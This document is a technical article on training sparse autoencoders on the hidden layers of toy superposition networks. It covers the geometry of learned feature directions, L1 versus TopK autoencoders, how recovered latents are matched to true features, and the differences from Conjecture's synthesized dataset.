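# Sparse autoencoders trained on the hidden layers of toy superposition models

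## The toy network, its hidden layer and the sparse autoencoder

In superposition, a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden activations, and the directions overlap because they outnumber the dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on those activations to recover the directions. Researchers can't directly check an SAE's results on a language model because nobody knows the true directions. A toy superposition model is a network that, in many experiments, has at most a few dozen inputs. The experimenter chooses its features in advance, and its weights show exactly which direction belongs to each feature, so researchers can compare the SAE's directions with the true ones.

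Most of the method comes from two papers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the toy network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described the SAE design that many later experiments start from in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and applied it to a small language model. Training an SAE on the toy network's hidden layer combines the two. This differs from the test in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, where the researchers constructed the activations directly from known features instead of taking them from a trained network.

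### Sparse inputs and a narrow hidden layer

The input is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each $x_i$ is zero with probability $1-p$ and is otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With $p = 0.05$, a feature is zero in 19 out of 20 samples on average. In the basic version, the features are independent.

The network squeezes $x$ into $m$ hidden dimensions, with $m < n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

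$$h = Wx = \sum_i x_i w_i, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Column $i$ of $W$ is the vector $w_i$, the true direction of feature $i$. The same matrix serves on the way in and on the way out, which leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to a feature. Training minimises a squared error with a weight $I_i$, the importance, on each feature:

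$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Before the bias and the ReLU, output $i$ equals

$$w_i \cdot h = |w_i|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j.$$

The first term is the signal. Everything under the sum is interference, a false signal from other features that happen to be on.

Training can accept interference because sharing a dimension can produce less error than leaving a feature out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, two features in one dimension, for features that are either 0 or 1. If the network stores one feature and ignores the other, it makes an error of 1 whenever the ignored feature is on, so the expected error is $p$, the probability that a feature is on. The network can instead store the two in opposite directions, as an antipodal pair, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. The outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$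 are then exactly right unless both features are on at once. When both are on, $h = 0$ and each output is wrong by 1, so the expected error is $2p^2$. This is lower than $p$ whenever $p < 1/2$. At $p = 0.05$, the expected error is 0.005 with the antipodal pair and 0.05 with one feature ignored.

The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of the same $h$ explains only half the variance of each feature, however small $p$ becomes. Likewise, Elhage and colleagues point out that a network trained with a linear output never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

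For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss by the number of features that are on. With five features at $p = 0.05$, about 77% of samples have no feature on, 20% have one, and only 2.3% have two or more. The error on single-feature samples therefore dominates, and on those samples a negative false signal adds no error because the ReLU sets it to zero. This is why the trained networks tend to use feature directions that point away from each other.

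### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five equally important features in two dimensions at $p = 0.05$, the true directions formed a regular pentagon, though not on every run. Gradient descent has trouble in two dimensions, so they fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. With dense inputs, the same kind of network keeps two features at right angles and drops the other three.

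In the pentagon, each direction has two neighbours 72 degrees away (cosine 0.309) and two farther directions 144 degrees away (cosine $-0.809$). Suppose only feature 1 is on, with value 1.

| Output | Readout, unit-length directions, no bias | After the ReLU | After the ReLU, with $\lvert w\rvert^2 = 1.447$ and $b = -0.447$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Features 2 and 5 (neighbours) | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |
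| Features 3 and 4 (distant) | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the two large false signals because they are negative. The two smaller ones are positive and pass through. Only a negative bias can remove those, but it also subtracts from the real signal, so the directions have to be longer to compensate. The last column shows a setting that reduces the neighbours to zero and still returns 1 for feature 1.

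That setting is less accurate at lower values. Output 1 is now $1.447x - 0.447$, so a feature at 0.5 is reconstructed as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 is reconstructed as zero. The squared error, summed over all five outputs and averaged over the values of a single active feature, is 0.064 with unit lengths and no bias, 0.032 with the setting in the table, and 0.018 with a milder setting of $|w|^2 = 1.2$ and $b = -0.2$. We would therefore expect a trained pentagon to have a slight negative bias and directions a little longer than 1, as Elhage and colleagues report.

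When two features are active at once, the hidden vector can be ambiguous. If features 1 and 3 both have value 1, their directions add up to $w_1 + w_3 = 0.618\,w_2$, which is the same hidden vector that feature 2 alone would produce at value 0.618. No decoder, whether the toy network's own or any SAE, can determine from $h$ which of the two inputs produced it. This is rare at small $p$, but it means that a test of an SAE's firing cannot reasonably require it to be correct on every input.

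### How much of a dimension a feature has

Elhage and colleagues measure sharing with a quantity they call feature dimensionality. Let $\hat w_i = w_i/|w_i|$ be column $i$ scaled to length 1. The measure divides the column's squared length by the sum of the squared projections of all the columns onto $\hat w_i$:

$$D_i = |w_i|^2 \Big/ \sum_j (w_j \cdot \hat w_i)^2.$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. If $w_i$ is at right angles to every other direction, only the $j = i$ term is nonzero and $D_i = 1$, which means the feature has a dimension to itself. Each member of an antipodal pair has $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 0.5$. In the pentagon the denominator is $1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2 = 2.5$, so $D_i = 0.4$, and the five features add up to exactly two dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the general rule that the $D_i$ of all nonzero columns add up to at most $m$.

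$D_i$ is a ratio, so it can equal 1 even for a feature the network has all but dropped, such as one whose column has length 0.01 but is at right angles to the rest. The norm has to be checked separately, because $|w_i|^2$ is close to 1 for a represented feature and close to 0 for a dropped one.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) prints the formula for $D_i$ without the hat on $\hat w_i$. This changes nothing for columns of length 1, but otherwise it divides the original $D_i$ by $|w_i|^2$. For 160 features in 20 dimensions with $p = 0.01$, Bal reports a value near 0.08 for every feature, low enough to suggest that the network had dropped them all, but then finds a mean $|w_i|^2$ of about 1.40. The network had represented all the features, each overlapping a little with many others. Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 gives about 0.11 under the original definition, close to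 the $20/160 = 0.125$ each feature would have if they shared the dimensions evenly.

Omitting the hat causes a larger error when inputs are dense. Bal classes all 160 features as dedicated when $p = 1$, which the original definition rules out because 160 features cannot each have their own dimension in a 20-dimensional space. This is probably because a network trained on dense inputs projects onto some 20-dimensional subspace, so that $WW^\top = I$. Then $\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = |w_i|^2$, and the formula without the hat gives 1 for every column, whatever its length.

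A feature's column norm also determines whether an SAE could find it. For the SAE experiments, Bal trained a toy network with 32 features, 8 hidden dimensions, $p = 0.05$ and importance falling as $0.9^i$. Ten columns shrank to nearly zero and 22 features remained, which gives a superposition ratio of $22/8 = 2.75$. Missing those ten features does not count as an SAE failure, because they left no direction in the hidden layer to recover.

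The toy network's own training also needs checking, because rare features produce few useful gradients and an undertrained network can look superposed. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, each feature can have its own dimension, yet at $p = 0.01$ Bal found about 82% of features apparently in superposition after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension.

### The autoencoder on the hidden layer

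The individual hidden units do not help find the feature directions. Rotating the hidden space and $W$ together leaves every output the same, because $W^\top W$ does not change. In the pentagon, a single hidden unit responds to most of the five features, and an arbitrary rotation determines which ones.

The SAE receives only samples of $h$. It never has access to $x$ or $W$. It has its own hidden units, called latents, usually many more than $m$: Bal's have 128 latents for 8 dimensions. In the design of Bricken and colleagues, latent $j$ has the activation

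$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j \cdot (h - a) + c_j\big),$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat h = a + \sum_j f_j d_j, \qquad |d_j| = 1.$$

The encoder direction $e_j$, together with the bias $c_j$, decides when the latent fires and how strongly. The decoder direction $d_j$ is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it does. The shared offset $a$ comes off the input and goes back on at the end. Training minimises the average over samples of

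$$|h - \hat h|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the rule $|d_j| = 1$, the penalty would not encourage sparsity, because the SAE could halve every activation and double every decoder direction, which lowers the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

The pentagon shows why this penalty should favour the true directions. Suppose feature 2 is on and $h = w_2$, with unit lengths. One latent with decoder direction $w_2$ reconstructs it with an activation of 1. Latents along $w_1$ and $w_3$ can also reconstruct it perfectly, but each needs an activation of 1.618, for a total of 3.24, so the single latent has the lower penalty. The penalty can also cause errors. When features 1 and 3 are on together, the SAE can reconstruct the sample with the lowest penalty by weakly activating the latent for feature 2, even though feature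 2 is off.

The L1 penalty makes every activation too small. If one latent already has the right direction and the right amount is $s$, the loss is $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$ (or at zero, if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty. Its TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each sample and sets the others to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Makhzani and Frey introduced the idea in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), where they used it to learn features for image classification. With TopK, the experimenter sets L0, the average number of active latents per sample, directly through $k$, whereas with L1 it depends on the choice of $\lambda$.

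Bal measured the shrinkage on the 22-feature network. He kept each SAE's selected latents and decoder fixed and re-fitted only the activations. For an L1 SAE with an L0 of about 4, the activations rose by 22.5% on average and the reconstruction error fell by 91.2%. For a TopK SAE with $k = 4$, the error fell by 64.8% but the average activation barely changed ($-0.05\%$). The TopK activations were therefore imprecise but had no overall bias towards zero.

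TopK has its own drawback in this setting, because $k$ is fixed while the number of active features varies from sample to sample. With 22 represented features at $p = 0.05$, an average of 1.1 are active, and about a third of samples have none. Even $k = 4$ therefore usually selects more latents than there are active features. Bal's version applies a ReLU after the selection, which sets any selected latent with a negative value to zero, so fewer than $k$ latents may be active. The ReLU also prevents a latent from subtracting its decoder direction.

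The encoder direction $e_j$ and the decoder direction $d_j$ can differ. Some researchers tie the weights to make them equal, as in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), so that each latent stands for a single direction in activation space. Bricken and colleagues leave the weights untied, and in their trained SAEs the encoder directions tilt away from the directions of similar features.

### Matching latents to features

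The latents come out in no particular order, and the length of $w_i$ carries over to the activation rather than to the unit-length $d_j$. A comparison therefore has to ignore order and length. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(w_i, d_j) = \frac{w_i \cdot d_j}{|w_i|\,|d_j|},$$

which is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for vectors at right angles and $-1$ for opposite ones. For each true direction the experimenter takes the latent with the highest score and counts the feature as recovered if the score clears a bar. Bal sets the bar at 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees.

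Bal also takes the absolute value first, so $-0.95$ counts as much as $0.95$. This is reasonable for comparing lines, but it overstates the match for a latent that can only add its decoder direction, since a latent with $d_j = -w_i$ pushes the reconstruction away from feature $i$. Signed and unsigned matching differ most for antipodal pairs. One latent along the shared line scores close to 1 for both features under unsigned matching, but close to 1 for one and close to $-1$ for the other under signed matching.

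The significance of a 0.90 score depends on the dimension. In the pentagon, a score of 0.90 is meaningless if the sign is ignored. The five true directions and their opposites sit 36 degrees apart, so any direction in the plane lies within 18 degrees of one of them and has an unsigned score of at least 0.95 for some feature. In eight dimensions, a random direction has only about a one in a thousand chance of reaching an unsigned score of 0.90 for a given feature. But with 128 latents, about 11% of features would still have a match if the decoder directions were purely random. Recovery rates near that level are no evidence that the SAE has learned anything.

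After matching, we give each latent the number of its feature, so $e_i$ and $d_i$ belong to the latent matched with $w_i$. The decoder direction $d_i$ should line up with $w_i$, which cosine similarity tests directly. Cosine similarity can also compare the encoder direction $e_i$ with $w_i$, but a good encoder direction need not be parallel to $w_i$, because it has to pick out feature $i$ from overlapping neighbours. The firing pattern can be checked on samples, where $f_i$ should be positive when $x_i$ is, and zero otherwise. Bal tests the first condition by switching on feature $i$ alone in 500 samples and recording the fraction on which the matched latent fires.

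## How a trained hidden layer differs from synthesized sparse data

The hidden layer of the standard toy network, $h = \sum_i x_i w_i$, is linear in its inputs, so each activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions $w_i$. An experimenter can produce data of the same form without training a network by picking $n$ directions $u_i$, drawing the same sparse inputs, and computing $\sum_i x_i u_i$. If $u_i = w_i$ for every $i$, the two datasets are identical.

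If the inputs are the same, an SAE can perform differently on a trained hidden layer than on synthesized data only because training produces a different $W$. Adding another linear layer would not change this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that, for data with a little Gaussian noise, multiplying the activations by another matrix changes the directions and the noise covariance, but the result is still a sum of the same sparse features.

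### Conjecture's synthesized dataset

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then researchers at Conjecture, ran an early test on synthesized data in 2022. They drew 512 feature directions at random from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions. On average, five features were active per sample, each with a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and some features fired much more often than others. Their post also describes the features as correlated, but the procedure draws one correlated set of firing probabilities and keeps it for the whole dataset. Given those probabilities, each feature fires independently of the rest, as the authors agreed after a reader pointed it out. This makes the inputs closer to those of the basic toy network than the description suggests.

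The SAE had a ReLU encoder, unit-length decoder directions, an L1 penalty and, in the main runs, 512 latents. For each feature's true direction, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction, then averaged over features. This average was high for penalty coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3, and it stayed high with up to eight times as many latents as features. The researchers had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions, and this happened when the penalty was too small.

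Their loss averages the squared error over the 256 dimensions and the penalty over the latents, so their coefficients are not directly comparable with $\lambda$ in the loss given earlier. With 512 latents, their range corresponds to $\lambda$ between 0.015 and 0.15. The averaging also explains at least part of why SAEs with more latents needed larger coefficients, since doubling the number of latents halves the penalty on each one.

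### Polygons and pairs instead of random directions

The cosine similarity between two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.06 for $m = 256$ and 0.35 for $m = 8$. In Conjecture's dataset, a typical feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature is about 0.2 in absolute value, so its interference comes in small amounts from hundreds of other features.

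Training often concentrates interference within small groups of features instead. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity, then divided the 30 dimensions by the approximate number of features each network represented. The ratio stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity because the features formed antipodal pairs. Other features formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons or square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions). Different groups occupied orthogonal subspaces, so a feature in one group caused no interference in another. The researchers suspected that some of this regularity was specific to their toy network.

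In some trained networks, the features do not fall into small groups. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) reports that the learned $W$ sometimes resembles an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of directions has the same absolute overlap and that overlap is as small as possible. It also reports that the table of inner products $W^\top W$ looks similar for an approximately centred frame of this kind and for a matrix of random Gaussian entries. Random directions are therefore a reasonable substitute for the learned ones in such networks. The network Bal trained, with 160 features in 20 dimensions, may be another example, since each feature overlaps a little with many others.

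For $n$ unit-length feature directions in $m$ dimensions, interference can be measured by summing each feature's squared overlaps with all the others, then averaging over features. This average cannot be lower than $n/m - 1$. Random directions give $(n-1)/m$ on average, which is almost exactly 1 higher. At Conjecture's ratio of two features per dimension, random directions therefore give about 2, twice the minimum of 1. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark for SAEs on synthesized data, uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Random directions there would give 21.3 against a minimum of 20.3, a difference of about 5%, though the benchmark also adjusts its directions to reduce the overlaps. By this measure, a learned $W$ can improve most on a random one at low superposition ratios, which is where most toy networks are.

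Training also adjusts the feature directions to how often each feature fires. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in their five-feature pentagon fire more often, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it fire less often, the others moved closer, and below some frequency the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature's column at zero. Conjecture's generator assigned directions without regard to frequency, so it did not place common features farther from the others.

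### Lengths and dropped features

All of Conjecture's directions had length 1, and all feature values came from the same range. Features in a real network need not share a scale, and when a reader asked about this choice, the authors replied that there was no principled reason for it.

In a trained $W$, the column lengths vary, which affects the SAE in two ways. First, failing to reconstruct feature $i$ when it fires alone adds about $p|w_i|^2/3$ to the SAE's average squared error, for values uniform between 0 and 1, so halving the column's length quarters this error. Second, the L1 penalty zeroes out a larger share of a feature's values when its column is short. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent with the right direction stays at zero whenever $|w_i|x_i$ is below 0.05, which removes the lowest 5% of the feature's values for a column of length 1 and the lowest 20% for a column of length 0.25.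 The importance weights $I_i$ do not appear in the SAE's loss, so they affect the SAE only through the columns that the toy network learned.

Some columns have almost no length, like the ten that Bal's network dropped. To count the rest, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) defines an effective number of represented features, $r$, as a participation ratio of the norms. If 22 columns have equal length and ten are zero, $r$ is 22. When $r \leq m$, the represented features can all be at right angles, in which case the layer has no superposition even though $n > m$. Synthesized data avoids this problem because every direction the experimenter chose is in the data if its feature ever fires.

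Features that the network drops can distort a recovery score in either direction. Bal's network represented 22 of its 32 features, so an SAE that found every direction in the hidden layer would score 69% if the score counted all 32. Bal avoids this by scoring only the 22. Counting dropped features can also inflate the score, because cosine similarity ignores length and a latent can match a near-zero column by luck. This seems to have happened in Bal's runs. In a repeat of the experiment, the TopK SAE with $k = 4$ matched all 22 represented features at the 0.90 threshold, along with two of the ten dropped ones. With $k = 13$, the SAE matched 18 represented features and three dropped ones.

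At the chance rate of about 11% worked out earlier, one of the ten would match, so two or three matches are not very surprising. These matches don't show that the SAE recovered anything useful. An experimenter should exclude the dropped features from both the hits and the misses.

### Negative overlaps

Training favours negative overlaps between feature directions over positive ones because the output ReLU removes negative interference. By contrast, about half of the overlaps between random directions are positive.

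The average overlap cannot be strongly negative when there are many directions. The squared length of the sum of $n$ unit-length directions is $n$ plus all the pairwise inner products. This cannot be negative, so the average cosine between two different directions is at least $-1/(n-1)$. A pentagon reaches this limit at $-0.25$, a triangle at $-0.5$ and an antipodal pair at $-1$. For 512 directions taken together, the limit is $-0.002$. Strongly negative overlaps are therefore possible only in small groups, or between a feature and a few of its neighbours.

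Negative overlaps also help the SAE, because its encoder usually has a ReLU too. Suppose a latent's encoder direction is $w_i$. A feature that overlaps negatively with $w_i$ pushes the latent's input below zero, so the latent stays off. A positive overlap pushes the input above zero, so the SAE needs a negative bias or a different encoder direction to keep the latent off.

### Why antipodal pairs defeat the usual guarantees

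Much of the mathematics of sparse recovery takes no account of the sign of an overlap. One standard measure is coherence, $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. A classic theorem assumes that the directions are known and guarantees that a code with $k$ active features is the only one that sparse if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

For random directions at the sizes Conjecture used, $\mu$ is about 0.28 and the guarantee covers two active features. The dataset had five active features on average and the SAE still found the directions, so the guarantee is conservative even for random directions. It covers only one active feature for a pentagon, where $\mu = 0.809$, and none for an antipodal pair, where $\mu = 1$.

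Other guarantees have the same problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements. The vectors must be sparse, and the projection must roughly preserve the distances between them (the restricted isometry property). An antipodal pair violates the second condition because the input where both features are 1 maps to the same point as the input where both are 0. Elhage and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of hidden dimensions in their toy network, but the proof assumes this property, so it does not apply to the antipodal networks they found.

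A guarantee based on absolute overlaps cannot cover antipodal pairs. The absolute overlap is 1 both when $w_2 = -w_1$ and when $w_2 = w_1$, so the guarantee must either cover both cases or exclude both. It must exclude both because when $w_2 = w_1$, $h = (x_1 + x_2)w_1$, and the two features can't be distinguished from $h$.

The original pair, with $h = (x_1 - x_2)\,w_1$, is recoverable because feature values are never negative. If values could have either sign, feature 1 alone at $+1$ and feature 2 alone at $-1$ would produce the same $h$. With non-negative values, the two features always land on opposite sides of zero when active alone, so two latents with opposite decoder directions can represent them separately, one for each side. This illustrates Shi and colleagues' general point that a claim of recovery has to specify the inputs as well as the readout.

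The exception is a sample on which both features fire. At 0.7 and 0.3, they produce the same vector as feature 1 alone at 0.4. For independent features, the share of the pair's active samples on which this happens is

$$\frac{P(\text{both on})}{P(\text{at least one on})} = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p},$$

which is 2.6% at $p = 0.05$ and 5.3% at $p = 0.1$. For one member of the pair at $p = 0.05$, the partner is off on 95% of the samples where that member fires. On 2.5% the partner has the larger value and hides it completely, and on the remaining 2.5% it appears weaker than it is.

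These collisions should do little harm to directional recovery. Even when both features fire, their joint contribution stays on the same line through the origin, so the SAE has no new direction to learn. The collisions do make the firing less accurate. Separately, Bal found pairs where the SAE did not give each half of the line its own latent. If features are not independent, the collisions may be rarer than the formula gives. Elhage and colleagues found that training tends to place features that seldom fire together in opposing directions, and features that often fire together at right angles. A random $W$ has no such tendency.

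Absolute overlap is also a poor measure of how hard a trained layer is for a sparse autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by averaging, over all features, each one's largest absolute cosine with any other. Their benchmark scores about 0.15. A layer made entirely of antipodal pairs would score 1, the maximum, although each feature interferes with only one other. The measure works for their random directions, which almost never include exact opposites, but it would give a misleading ranking of trained toy networks.

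### Should a trained network supply the data?

In the comments on Conjecture's post, one reader asked why the researchers had not trained a narrow autoencoder like the toy network and applied the SAE to its hidden layer, which seemed more realistic to the reader than using hand-made directions. The researchers answered that the learned polygons are roughly points spread as far apart as possible on a sphere, and that random points in 256 dimensions are spread out in about the same way. Choosing directions at random also let them avoid training a potentially very large matrix. They added that they could be convinced otherwise.

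Their answer is half right. The most widely spaced arrangement of 512 points in 256 dimensions is known to be 256 antipodal pairs, with each pair at right angles to all the others. Random directions resemble this arrangement in that almost any two are close to a right angle. But they lack the exactly opposite vectors that cause all the interference in the ideal arrangement. The test therefore included no antipodal pairs, which training often produces and which, as the last section showed, are awkward to score.

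Another group of readers, crediting the commenter Charlie Steiner, thought that two features per dimension was a very favourable ratio. They first expected the dataset to contain mostly antipodal pairs instead of strongly interfering features. They then noticed that random directions would not form pairs, and kept the prediction only for a network that learned its own directions. The authors replied that they had not considered the importance of strong interference. They agreed that strong interference was the right regime for real networks, and thought it probably explained much of the mismatch between their synthesized data and the small language model they had also trained SAEs on.

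How easy the dataset was depends on the number of active features as well as the ratio. Liu and colleagues use $k \ln(n/k)$ as a rough unit for the number of dimensions needed to recover $k$ active features out of $n$ from a random projection. The true threshold may differ by a constant factor, but the unit allows a comparison.

| Data | Features and dimensions | Average active | Dimensions ÷ $k\ln(n/k)$ |
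|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 in 256 | 5 | 11 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 in 768 | 34 | 3.7 |
| Bal, represented features only | 22 in 8 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

On this scale, Conjecture's dataset had plenty of room, so the readers' worry was justified. Bal's network looks like the hardest of the three. But the scale's unit comes from random projections, so it doesn't account for how training arranged the directions in Bal's network, some of which form antipodal pairs.

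### A ReLU on the hidden layer

All of this depends on a linear hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues also studied a version with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, which is closer to the neurons in the middle of a transformer's feed-forward layers. In this version, the activations are not a sum of one fixed vector per feature. Suppose $W$ has columns $w_1 = (1, -0.5)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, and each active feature has value 1. Feature 1 alone gives $h = (1, 0)$ and feature 2 alone gives $(0, 1)$, but together they give $(1, 0.5)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. Feature 1 doesn't activate the second hidden unit on its own, but it halves that unit's response to feature 2.

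When feature $i$ fires alone, $h = x_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i)$, so the feature's true direction in the data is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i)$, not $w_i$. In the example, a latent that exactly matches feature 1's activations has a cosine similarity of 0.894 with $w_1$, so it would fail a threshold of 0.90 despite being correct.

In practice, the network often avoids the ReLU's nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues found that if the hidden layer has a bias, training makes it positive, which keeps the hidden units in the range where they behave linearly. Without a bias but with enough features, the network approximates one by averaging over many features. The activations are then close to a linear sum again, plus an offset. Elhage and colleagues considered this a serious weakness of the design, since the ReLU does nothing useful when the task is only to copy the input.

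"Toy Models of Superposition" gives the hidden layer's ReLU a purpose by training a network to output the absolute value of each input, with inputs between $-1$ and 1 and separate weights before and after the hidden layer. A comment on Conjecture's post proposed a similar network that computes in superposition and whose features the experimenter still knows. Conjecture's researchers liked the idea as a middle ground between toy data and language models. Scoring an SAE on such a layer takes more care because a single input variable can account for two directions. A positive value of input $i$ gives a hidden vector along $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i)$, and a negative value gives one along $\mathrm{ReLU}(-w_i)$, which is at right angles to the first.

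A nonlinearity does not necessarily destroy the sparse structure completely. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* passed three sparse features, compressed into two dimensions, through a small feed-forward network, and a plot of the outputs still looked like superposition. This is one small example judged by eye, and it does not measure how well an SAE would recover the directions.

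### A matched random control

No one appears to have published a comparison of the same SAE trained on a learned $W$ and on a random $W$ of the same size and column lengths. In the closest work, Liu and colleagues asked whether SAEs make two networks with the same features look more alike. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from random Gaussian projections and from projections trained together with a decoder, using 1,024 features of which 32 or 64 were active. They do not report results for the two kinds of projection separately or match the column lengths. Their score measures how well a linear regression on the recovered latents predicts another system. Such a regression can succeed even when the latents are invertible mixtures of the features, so a high score does not establish that any single decoder direction is correct.

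The missing experiment would take little compute. After training a toy network, the experimenter would record its $W$ and remove the dropped columns. For each remaining column $w_i$, they would draw a random unit vector $g_i$ and set $u_i = |w_i|\,g_i$, which has the same length as $w_i$ but a random direction. The same inputs $x$ would give two sets of activations, $\sum_i x_i w_i$ and $\sum_i x_i u_i$. The experimenter would then train one SAE on each set, with the same number of latents, sparsity setting and training schedule. Any consistent difference in recovery would be due to the angles between the columns.

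A comparison with random feature directions would need many draws, especially in few dimensions. With 22 random directions in eight dimensions, about one draw in ten contains two features with a cosine above 0.90, close enough for one latent to count as a match for both. Such a draw could make training look more helpful than it is.

A second control could separate the effect of signs from the effect of overlap in general. The experimenter keeps the learned $W$ but reverses a random half of its columns, which changes the signs of some overlaps but preserves every length and absolute overlap. Reversing one member of an antipodal pair makes the two directions identical, so no SAE can separate them and the result is known in advance. Pentagons and more diffuse arrangements are more informative, because reversing a column turns some of their harmless negative overlaps into positive ones. If recovery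 dropped there too, the advantage of a trained layer would come partly from the signs, which coherence and other measures of absolute overlap don't capture.

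## Decoder directions: when they match the true features

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes from $h$ which features are on, and overlapping directions make this hard. The decoder only has to reconstruct $h$ from the latents' activations. If those activations are correct, the best decoder consists of exactly the true directions, however much they overlap.

### The decoder as a regression

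If the activations $f_j$ are fixed, the L1 penalty is constant and the decoder affects only the squared error $|h - a - \sum_j f_j d_j|^2$. Finding the best decoder is then an ordinary linear regression of $h$ on the latents, with the columns $d_j$ as coefficients. For now, we ignore the rule that the columns must have unit length.

If latent $i$ equals $x_i$ for every feature, then $d_i = w_i$ gives zero error, because $h = \sum_i x_i w_i$. No other decoder does, provided that no feature is a linear function of the others. This holds for any inner products $w_i \cdot w_j$. Fitting the decoder is a regression of $h$ on the feature values. It would be unstable if those values were nearly copies of one another, but they stay independent even if two directions almost coincide.

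The decoder directions can also match the true features even when the latent activations are wrong. For an antipodal pair, the activations of the two latents differ from the feature values whenever both features are active. But $h = (f_1 - f_2)\,w_1$ on every sample, so the decoder columns $w_1$ and $-w_1$ can still reconstruct $h$.

For imperfect latents in general, the regression splits into one part per feature, because $h$ is a sum over features:

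$$d_i = \sum_j \beta_{ji}\, w_j,$$

where $\beta_{ji}$ is the coefficient on latent $i$ when all the latents together predict $x_j$. Column $i$ points along $w_i$ if latent $i$ helps to predict $x_i$ and adds nothing to the prediction of any other feature. With independent features, this holds whenever each latent responds to one feature only. The response can be inaccurate. A latent that misses its feature at random half the time still has the right column.

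If a latent also responds to a second feature, its decoder column can tilt away from the first feature's direction. Suppose $f_i = x_i + \varepsilon x_j$ and no other latent responds to feature $j$. If the two features have the same variance, column $i$ points along $w_i + \varepsilon w_j$. When $w_i$ and $w_j$ are at right angles, the column's cosine with $w_i$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, which stays above 0.90 until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.48. A latent can thus respond almost half as strongly to the wrong feature and still count as a match at a threshold of 0.90.

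The error moves to a different decoder column if the SAE also has a clean latent $f_j = x_j$. In that case $x_i = f_i - \varepsilon f_j$, and the two features contribute $f_i w_i + f_j (w_j - \varepsilon w_i)$ to $h$. The contaminated latent's column is now exactly right, while the clean latent's column tilts away from $w_i$. The experimenter therefore can't tell from a tilted column which latent is misfiring.

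Symmetry can also hide contamination, which makes regular arrangements an easy test of decoder directions. In the pentagon, a latent with encoder direction $w_1$ responds to feature 2 with strength 0.309, which by itself would turn column 1 by 15 degrees. But the latent responds equally to feature 5 on the other side, and the two effects cancel.

A feature with no latent doesn't distort the decoder directions if it fires independently of the other features, because the offset $a$ absorbs its average contribution. If it fires together with other features, their decoder columns pick up part of its direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports this effect in SAEs with 25 latents trained on synthetic data with 50 features whose firing was correlated. Even at the best L0, the latents mixed in components of features that had no latent of their own.

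### Whether the data determine the directions

An SAE has to learn the feature activations and the directions together, and more than one combination may fit the data. A dictionary, the full set of directions, is identifiable if no other dictionary fits the data equally well, apart from those that only reorder or rescale its directions. Shi and colleagues point out that accurate reconstruction cannot show which dictionary is correct, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same hidden-layer activations.

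There is no general list of conditions for identifiability. Each positive result that Shi and colleagues review relies on its own assumptions about the data or on extra access to the network. For example, Chen and colleagues (2025) guarantee recovery for a variant of the SAE when the activations follow a particular statistical model. Another result requires choosing the network's inputs and observing its outputs, whereas an SAE receives only sampled activations. Cui and colleagues (2025) derived the exact form of the best possible SAE in certain settings and found that it matches the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

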